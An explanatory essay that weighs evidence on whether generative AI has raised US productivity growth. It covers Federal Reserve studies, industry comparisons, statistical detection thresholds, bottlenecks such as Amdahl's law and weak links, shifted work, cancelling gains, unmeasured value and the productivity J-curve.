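The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that TFP has grown only modestly while labour productivity has grown strongly. American companies have been investing heavily, including in data centres for AI, so each worker has more equipment and software, which raises labour productivity but not TFP.

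The most direct assessment of AI's part in the increase is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which the Federal Reserve Board published on 12 November 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who are economists at the Board, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

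The timing and size of the pickup suggest that generative AI isn't its main cause. Productivity growth rose soon after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganised work around it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, put growth at 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. The faster pace added about 3.6% to output per hour over that period. In late 2024, workers reported that generative AI saved 1.4% of all hours. Even if they were right and turned every saved minute into equally valuable work, AI would account for well under half of the pickup.

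*Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI contributed 1.1% to productivity between 2022 and late 2024. Total productivity growth was 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so AI would account for more than a quarter of that growth. But the estimate is modelled from workers' reported time savings rather than measured, and it assumes that the reports are accurate and that the saved time was productive.

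### Which industries are growing faster

If AI were behind the pickup, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller, of the Kansas City Fed, compared industries' productivity growth with the share of companies in each that said they used AI. Productivity grew faster in industries where more companies used AI, by about 2 percentage points a year for every 10-point difference in that share.

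This relationship is too strong for AI to be its main cause. If it were causal, an industry in which every company used AI would grow 20 points a year faster than one in which none did. No experiment suggests an effect that large, least of all for companies whose staff mostly use AI for a few hours a week. More likely, industries where productivity was already growing fast, such as software publishing, were quick to adopt AI. AI use also accounts for only 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

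The link nearly disappears when industries are compared by their contribution to the national pickup, which depends on their size as well as their growth. AI use explains less than 3% of the differences in how much contributions rose. Manufacturing's contribution grew more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI. The pickup was also narrow, since the industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance. Retail, information, professional services and property contributed most, as they had before the pandemic.

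Soto and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve Board, grouped industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grew faster in highly exposed industries such as finance than in construction or hospitality, but that had long been true, and the gap did not clearly widen after generative AI arrived.

Executives, too, mostly speak of AI's benefits as being in the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) is based on a search of about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. By the end of 2025, about 15% of executives' remarks about productivity mentioned AI, according to Lichtenberg's report. About 95% of the remarks that mentioned AI described gains the executives expected rather than gains already made, and that share had not fallen since 2023. Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors about gains they have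 already made, so this is fairly good evidence that few companies had large ones to report.

### The case that AI is already visible

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the information sector, which includes software, publishing, broadcasting and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (October 2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An early effect should appear in this sector because programmers took up AI sooner than most people and the sector has some of the highest rates of AI use.

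It is compatible with the parallel trends Soto and colleagues found, because they combined the information sector with finance and professional services, which could hide a jump in one of the three. The comparison is also with the sector's own past, so the fact that software companies have always had fast productivity growth can't alone explain why it got faster.

Another possible explanation is that the sector sells AI as well as using it. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. If a company with a few thousand employees starts selling billions of dollars' worth of AI services, its industry's output per hour rises even if no programmer works faster. Separating this effect from the gains from using AI would require productivity figures for the information sector that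 exclude AI producers.

Even a real effect in one sector would at first raise national productivity growth only slightly. If a sector makes up a twentieth of the economy and its productivity growth rises by 4 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by 0.2 percentage points. So it is quite possible that AI has already sped up software production and that Carollo and colleagues are right about the country as a whole.

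In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) also find in their main model that AI raises productivity, though they qualify this with an alternative model. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. Those accounts have no separate line for AI, so any estimate of its effect has to be indirect.

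The San Francisco Fed finds a reason for optimism in the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also grew faster than TFP while companies were investing heavily in computers, and a productivity boom followed. The pattern is similar today, but this is only one precedent, and an investment boom that later disappointed would look the same at this stage.

### How large an effect has to be before it shows

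Productivity growth moves up and down from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so a small AI effect can be real and still impossible to see. A rough rule gives the smallest change that stands out from this variation:

smallest visible change ≈ 2 × normal yearly variation × √(1/years before + 1/years after)

Suppose annual productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point around its average, a round figure for illustration, and there are ten years of data from before AI. After three years of AI, average growth would have to change by at least 2 × √(1/10 + 1/3) ≈ 1.3 points to stand out from the usual variation. After ten years, it would still have to change by about 0.9 points. The rise that Çakır Melek and Miller found, from 1.2% to 2.5%, is at the three-year threshold.

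The table applies this rule to the estimates. The TFP figures are divided by 0.6 to convert them into labour productivity, and the effect is generously assumed to start at full strength.

| Estimate | Extra labour productivity growth per year | Years until it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Search-sized example, over ten years | 0.1 points | never |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 points | never |
| Workers' reported time savings, late 2022 to mid-2026 | 0.6 points | never |
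| Aghion and Bunel | 1.1 points | 5 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 4 to 7 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 points | 2 |

"Never" means that no amount of new data would be enough with only ten earlier years for comparison. A longer baseline would help, but it would include the computer boom of the 1990s and the slump that followed, which would make it unclear what counts as normal.

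The San Francisco Fed's more sophisticated model is just as inconclusive. It sorts the past 70 years into periods of high and low productivity growth and calculates the probability that the country is now in a high-growth period. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When the researchers used only data up to 1997, the results were also inconclusive about the 1990s boom, although it was well under way by then.

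They were also using today's corrected figures for the 1990s. Economists at the time had only the first versions, which made the boom harder to see. Recent figures are also unsettled. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) put productivity growth for 2024 at 2.7%, while Lichtenberg, writing 16 months later, put it at 2.3%. The figure may have been revised, or the two may have measured the year differently. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is several times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicts.

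Some gains may never appear in the statistics. Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists behind the St. Louis Fed's study of earnings calls, told Lichtenberg that things AI makes abundant will probably also become less valuable. Suppose a designer uses AI to make twice as many posters and sells them at half the price. Revenue stays the same, so statisticians who miss the fall in price will find no change in output, even though it has doubled. Soto and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem in services, where statisticians often calculate output from revenue. Gains can also be missed when prices rise. Carollo and colleagues think that software may have become more expensive partly because it now includes AI features. If statisticians treat that increase only as inflation, the improvement doesn't count as output.

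The rule can detect a change in growth but cannot identify its cause. Comparing industries is more promising than watching the national total, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once, so its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. Soto and colleagues suggest looking for a growing gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI.

For now, the absence of a clear AI effect in the national figures is evidence against the largest estimates. If AI had added 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2023, that would be more than the whole pickup, so growth from everything else would have had to slow. The absence is almost no evidence for or against the smaller estimates, because the figures would look much as they do even if workers had turned every hour they report saving into equally valuable work.

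## Why saved time can fail to become output

In a six-month randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, active users of an AI assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside office hours. But The Decoder reports that the researchers found no clear sign that people put the saved time into other tasks or changed how they worked overall.

Some of that time may have become leisure, as Suh and Oh argued for Korea. But saved time can fail to raise output even when people spend it working. The extra work may have to wait for a slower step, create more work for colleagues, be offset by a competitor's extra work, or find no buyers. Its value may also be left out of the national accounts or take years to appear. Several of these can happen at once, but the evidence for each is different.

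### One slow step limits the whole process

If AI makes a share *p* of a process *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a report takes ten hours, two of them spent looking things up, so *p* is 0.2. If a chatbot makes the lookups twice as fast, the report takes nine hours, and the writer finishes 11% more reports per hour. If the lookups become instant, the report still takes eight hours, and the gain is 25%. A better chatbot can't increase that gain without shortening the other eight hours of work. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

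| Share of the process AI speeds up | Gain if that share is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

As in the national forecasts, the share of the work affected matters more than the size of the speed-up. For example, doing a fifth of the work ten times as fast saves less time than doing half of it twice as fast.

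The formula fits one person who does every step and can move spare hours between steps. The gain can be smaller when different people do the steps. Suppose the housing charity's advisers draft ten letters a day, and its only solicitor can approve ten. If a chatbot doubles the drafting speed, the charity still sends ten letters a day, and the backlog of unapproved drafts grows by ten daily.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to whole economies and calls the slow steps "weak links". People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives two of Jones's examples. Software is only about 2% of the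 American economy, so even free software would have a limited effect on output. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones assumes is half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build weak links into a model in which tasks combine like this:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*, and *σ* (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* below 1, which makes every task essential. If all tasks but one were unlimited, output would equal the amount of that one task.

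The gain depends heavily on *σ*. If half of all inputs become unlimited and the other half stay as they are, this kind of formula gives a 19% rise in output when *σ* is 0.2, the same as Jones's figure, and a doubling when *σ* is 0.5. The calculation also leaves the replaced workers idle. If they could move to the jobs AI can't do, as the report writer moves from lookups to writing, the gain would be much larger.

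To support the model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American TFP from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved but never taken over any new tasks. They call the measurement behind this estimate "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

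Critics think the weak links will be overcome sooner than the model implies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the slowest steps, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks generally. Coey also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce that grows with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

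These replies are about how long the bottlenecks will last. They are reasonable objections to a forecast for 2075, but they give little reason to doubt that slow steps are limiting output now.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

The best evidence of a bottleneck comes from research laboratories. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They put most of that time into more research, so leisure can't explain much of the growth in backlogs.

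Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as running experiments or collecting data. This fits what scientists use chatbots for. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of drug discovery, where AI can propose large numbers of new molecules but testing them is still slow and expensive.

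Checking AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it has five and a quarter left. Unlike a mathematician checking a proof, a biologist may have to run the experiment that AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

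A longer backlog is not necessarily bad, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will probably make more discoveries if it picks them from a list of 100 than from one of 20. But the extra ideas have to be good, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the survey didn't look at their quality. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so many of the extra ideas may be minor.

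The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates and doesn't count discoveries. The researchers found the scientists through online panels, which may include too many keen AI users. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

A more direct test would be to add capacity at the slow step. If experiments are the bottleneck, hiring another technician should help a laboratory publish more, while giving its scientists a faster chatbot should mostly produce more ideas.

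### Work passed on to other people

A worker can save time by sending a colleague a polished chatbot draft with little substance, but the colleague can spend more time repairing it than the sender saved. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab call such drafts "workslop". The Decoder reports that 40% of workers in their survey had received some in the past month, and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

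If each of those workers received one such draft a month, repairs would take an average of 0.8 hours per worker across the whole workforce, or 0.5% of a 160-hour month. American workers say AI saves them 2% of their hours, so the repairs would cancel about a quarter of that saving. The share could be smaller, since people also sent each other poor drafts before they had AI.

Records of open-source software show a similar shift. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects before and after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It compares projects in the programming languages that the preview officially supported with projects in other languages. With Copilot, less active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests, and submissions needed 2.4% more rework. The most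 active developers, who do most of the checking, reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code contributions fell by 19%.

The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole 19% fall in experienced developers' coding. If every review takes the same time, 6.5% more reviews would use up 19% of a developer's coding time only if that developer already spent about three times as long reviewing as coding. Reviews of AI-assisted code may take longer, or the experienced developers may have willingly left some coding to newcomers. The projects still gained code overall, so Copilot seems to have shifted some work to the experts without cancelling the gain.

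A clearer failure came in January 2026, when the open-source project cURL stopped paying people to report security flaws. Its reviewers had been spending too much time on AI-written reports that didn't identify real flaws.

An experiment can overstate the benefit of AI if the people using it pass work on to colleagues who don't have it. Suppose a trial gives AI to half of a team. Each person with AI saves two hours a week, and each person without it loses an hour repairing their colleagues' drafts. The trial would show a three-hour gap between the two groups, but the average gain across the team is only half an hour per person. Randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without AI, and counting everyone's hours, would avoid this mistake as long as the drafts stay within the team.

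The same trial could distinguish a bottleneck, in which finished drafts wait for the next person, from shifted work, in which that person spends longer on the drafts than before.

### Gains that cancel out

The gains from faster work can cancel out when the work mainly takes customers, jobs or attention from someone else, as when estate agents win clients from each other. Much advertising works this way, and marketing staff saved more time than workers in any other occupation in the Danish survey. Job applications are an even clearer case, because an employer with one vacancy will hire one person however good the letters are.

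In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page, gave users on certain paid plans a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications from before and after the launch. The average job had about 51 applicants. People who got the tool were 5.2% more likely to hear back from an employer, though this result did not hold in all of the researchers' checks.

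The researchers found no change in interviews, hires, completed jobs or pay across the market as a whole. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, and employers gave more attention to applicants' past work on the site. If the tool did help its users, other applicants probably lost what those users gained.

Writing letters faster saves time, which is worth something even if nobody's chances of being hired improve. The loss comes when employers can no longer learn anything from the letters. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used earlier data from the same site to estimate how much employers learned from letters, then simulated a market without them. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total benefits to workers and employers fell by 1% in the simulation, so the lost information was worth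 slightly more than the time saved by not writing letters. Real letters are still somewhat informative, so the loss so far is probably smaller.

Scientists also compete for readers and grants. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI helps individual careers but narrows the range of topics scientists collectively study. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of a later version, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The scientists who took up AI may have been more productive to begin with. The study also covers many kinds of AI besides chatbots.

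If rivalry explains the missing output, the advantage of having AI should shrink as competitors get it too. Freelancer.com could test this by giving the tool to everyone in some job categories and to nobody in others. More hires or better work in the categories with the tool would be evidence against the rivalry explanation, but a higher success rate for individual users would not.

### Cheaper work that nobody buys more of

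A company that needs one market report a month may not want two just because each takes five hours instead of ten. If it still orders one, output stays the same and the writer has five spare hours. Productivity then rises only if the company pays for fewer hours or the writer finds something else useful to do.

Buyers usually want somewhat more of something when it gets cheaper. If the hours needed to make each unit halve, the price halves too, and people buy 40% more, total hours fall by 30%. If people buy twice as much, total hours stay the same. Farming is the classic example of hours falling. People didn't eat many times more food when machines made it cheaper to grow, and most farm workers eventually moved to other jobs. So limited demand for one product needn't hold back a whole economy, but it takes time for workers to move to other jobs.

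There is little direct evidence of this for chatbots. One hint comes from an experiment by Wiles and Horton, described by Cui, Dias and Ye, in which employers who got AI help writing job advertisements posted more of them but did not hire more people. Many of the extra advertisements were probably for jobs the employers didn't much need to fill. Executives' forecasts are also consistent with saved time not becoming output, since the executives expected about half of AI's productivity gain to come from employing fewer people.

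However, when goods become cheaper, people often find unforeseen uses for them. Computing power became vastly cheaper, and people bought far more of it. Demand for software and medical care could well grow in the same way, but demand for internal reports and routine letters is much less likely to.

If demand is limited, prices and hours worked should both fall in the same line of work, while sales hardly rise. A bottleneck should instead raise prices and waiting times at the slow step.

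### Value that the accounts leave out

Some saved time could not become measured output because people saved it on unpaid tasks at home, which GDP mostly leaves out. Economists still count such a task as production if someone could pay another person to do it.

AI can lower GDP while making people better off. Suppose someone who used to pay an accountant $200 to fill in a tax return now does it with a chatbot for free. The return still gets done, but GDP is $200 lower. If the accountant's output per hour was above the national average, measured labour productivity falls slightly too.

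Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, think shifts from paid services to unpaid work at home could become important. Eight kinds of paid service that households can partly provide for themselves, including childcare and food services, accounted for about 11% of US nonfarm jobs in 1990 and 15.7% in 2025. But time saved at home can also raise measured output later. Washing machines and other appliances helped many women take paid jobs, and Coyle and colleagues say this boosted measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s.

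One way to value a free service is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) did this for chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, using online choice experiments.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment to give up chatbots for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users in the United States | 98 million | 115 million |
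| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The 2026 total is a little over half a percent of GDP. It depends on a minority of people who value chatbots very highly. If every user valued them at the median, the total would be about $16 billion.

The comparison is unusually good for a survey because people who gave up chatbots for a month would still have had search engines. The payment they wanted should therefore reflect what chatbots add to search. But people who used chatbots at work wanted larger payments, so part of the surplus may be an easier working day rather than a benefit at home.

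Brynjolfsson and Collis had earlier estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at four large companies. They say the surplus doesn't appear in GDP because most of the benefit goes to users, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Sex, Drugs, Economics (2025), an economics blog, objects that comparing the surplus with GDP may be misleading, because GDP measures production. Every useful product has a consumer surplus, and people don't count the surplus from tap water, for example, when working out how rich a country is.

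The national accounts can understate how much people value free chatbots. That doesn't explain what happened to the time people saved in paid jobs, because GDP would include any extra goods or services their employers sold.

### What search engines saved

The same thing happened with search engines. In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) had people answer questions either on the web or in a library without web access. Some questions were real queries from a major search engine, and others came from users of an online reference service.

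| | Web | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question, search-engine queries | 7 | 22 |
| Minutes per question, reference questions | 9 | 19 |
| Questions with an answer found | 100% | 87% to 90% |
| Factual answers that were correct | 66% | 43% |

Using the web cut the time needed to answer the search-engine queries by 68%, a larger saving than chatbots achieved over search in any of the experiments. The true saving was larger, because the times cover only questions that people managed to answer both with and without the web. A search took seven minutes, so even a chatbot that answered instantly could save at most another seven minutes on such a question, less than half of the 15 minutes that search had already saved.

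Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, estimated what these minutes were worth in dollars. According to The Technium, he estimated that the average user made one search a day, then reduced the saving because people ask more questions when answers are easier to get. This left 3.75 minutes a day, equivalent to saving 15 minutes on one search in four. At average American earnings of $22 an hour, that is worth $1.37 a day, or about $500 a year, by the calculation in MediaPost. For 130 million people, the total is $65 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of GDP at the time. Varian acknowledged that the estimate leaves out the trip to the library, in a passage quoted in Scottish Broadband's *Varian tries to evaluate the worth of the Internet* (2013).

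Hardly any of this $65 billion could appear directly in GDP. Search is free to users, so the national accounts mainly record what advertisers pay for it, which has no fixed relation to the time users save.

Time saved at work can add to GDP, unlike time saved at home. Varian's 3.75 minutes a day add up to about 23 hours a year. Even if all of that had been working time and workers had used it all to produce more, output per hour would have risen by a one-time 1.1% or so. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be too small to see in the national figures, as would a gain from chatbots as large as the one from search.

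### Gains that come later

Companies may need years to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. During that time, their staff spend hours on training, new procedures and tidying data. Statisticians count those hours as labour but mostly don't count the new procedures as output, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, when the new procedures start to raise output, productivity seems to grow faster than it does. Economists call this the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity, plotted over time, dips and then climbs like a letter J.

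A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a day. For a year, five of them redesign how the company works while the other 95 produce 95 units a day, so measured labour productivity falls by 5%. The next year, the five return to production and all 100 workers together make 110 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the company is only 10% more productive than when it started.

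Computers are the usual precedent for a delay between adopting a technology and seeing productivity gains. The economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the gains didn't show up there until the late 1990s. Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed said that electricity took several decades to raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise factories and retrain workers. Ozkan's colleague Aakash Kalyani said that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a delay of only three to five years for AI would be a huge change.

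Some evidence suggests that companies need to invest in more than AI itself. A study of European companies by Aldasoro and colleagues, described in The Decoder, finds that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in companies that had also invested in software, data and training. The J-curve predicts this, but companies that invest in all of these may also be better run in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

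Other signs of investment are less convincing. Kalyani notes that companies that speak well of AI have increased their spending on research and equipment, but much of that growth is at the large technology companies building AI. The J-curve explanation depends on unmeasured investment by companies that use AI, and spending on data centres is already measured.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who has long argued for the J-curve, thinks the productivity gains it predicts have begun. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put American productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous ten years. But the article adds that the data are noisy, that spending on AI infrastructure could account for the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Federal Reserve Board economists, as described earlier, attribute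 little of the pickup to AI.

The J-curve is hard to refute because it fits almost any national productivity figure. Flat or falling productivity can be explained by companies still investing, and rising productivity by that investment paying off. Kalyani told Lichtenberg that nobody knows in advance what signal would show that AI's gains had arrived. For many years, a long delay would also look the same as no gain.

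Researchers can check some of the theory's claims inside companies. For unmeasured reorganisation to hide a 1% gain in output per hour, workers would have to spend about 1% of their time on it, or 24 minutes each in a 40-hour week. Researchers could use surveys to measure that time. If most companies have handed out chatbot accounts but changed nothing else, they aren't making the investment that is supposed to be hiding the gains. The gains might still come later, but the statistics wouldn't be missing much now.

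The best evidence against the J-curve would be that companies that reorganised around AI early were no more productive, several years after finishing, than similar companies that hadn't reorganised. Researchers would need to choose the companies and the number of years in advance, since otherwise supporters of the J-curve could always say that more time was needed. If AI takes as long as Kalyani says earlier technologies did, national statistics may not settle the question before the 2040s, but this kind of comparison could settle it much sooner.
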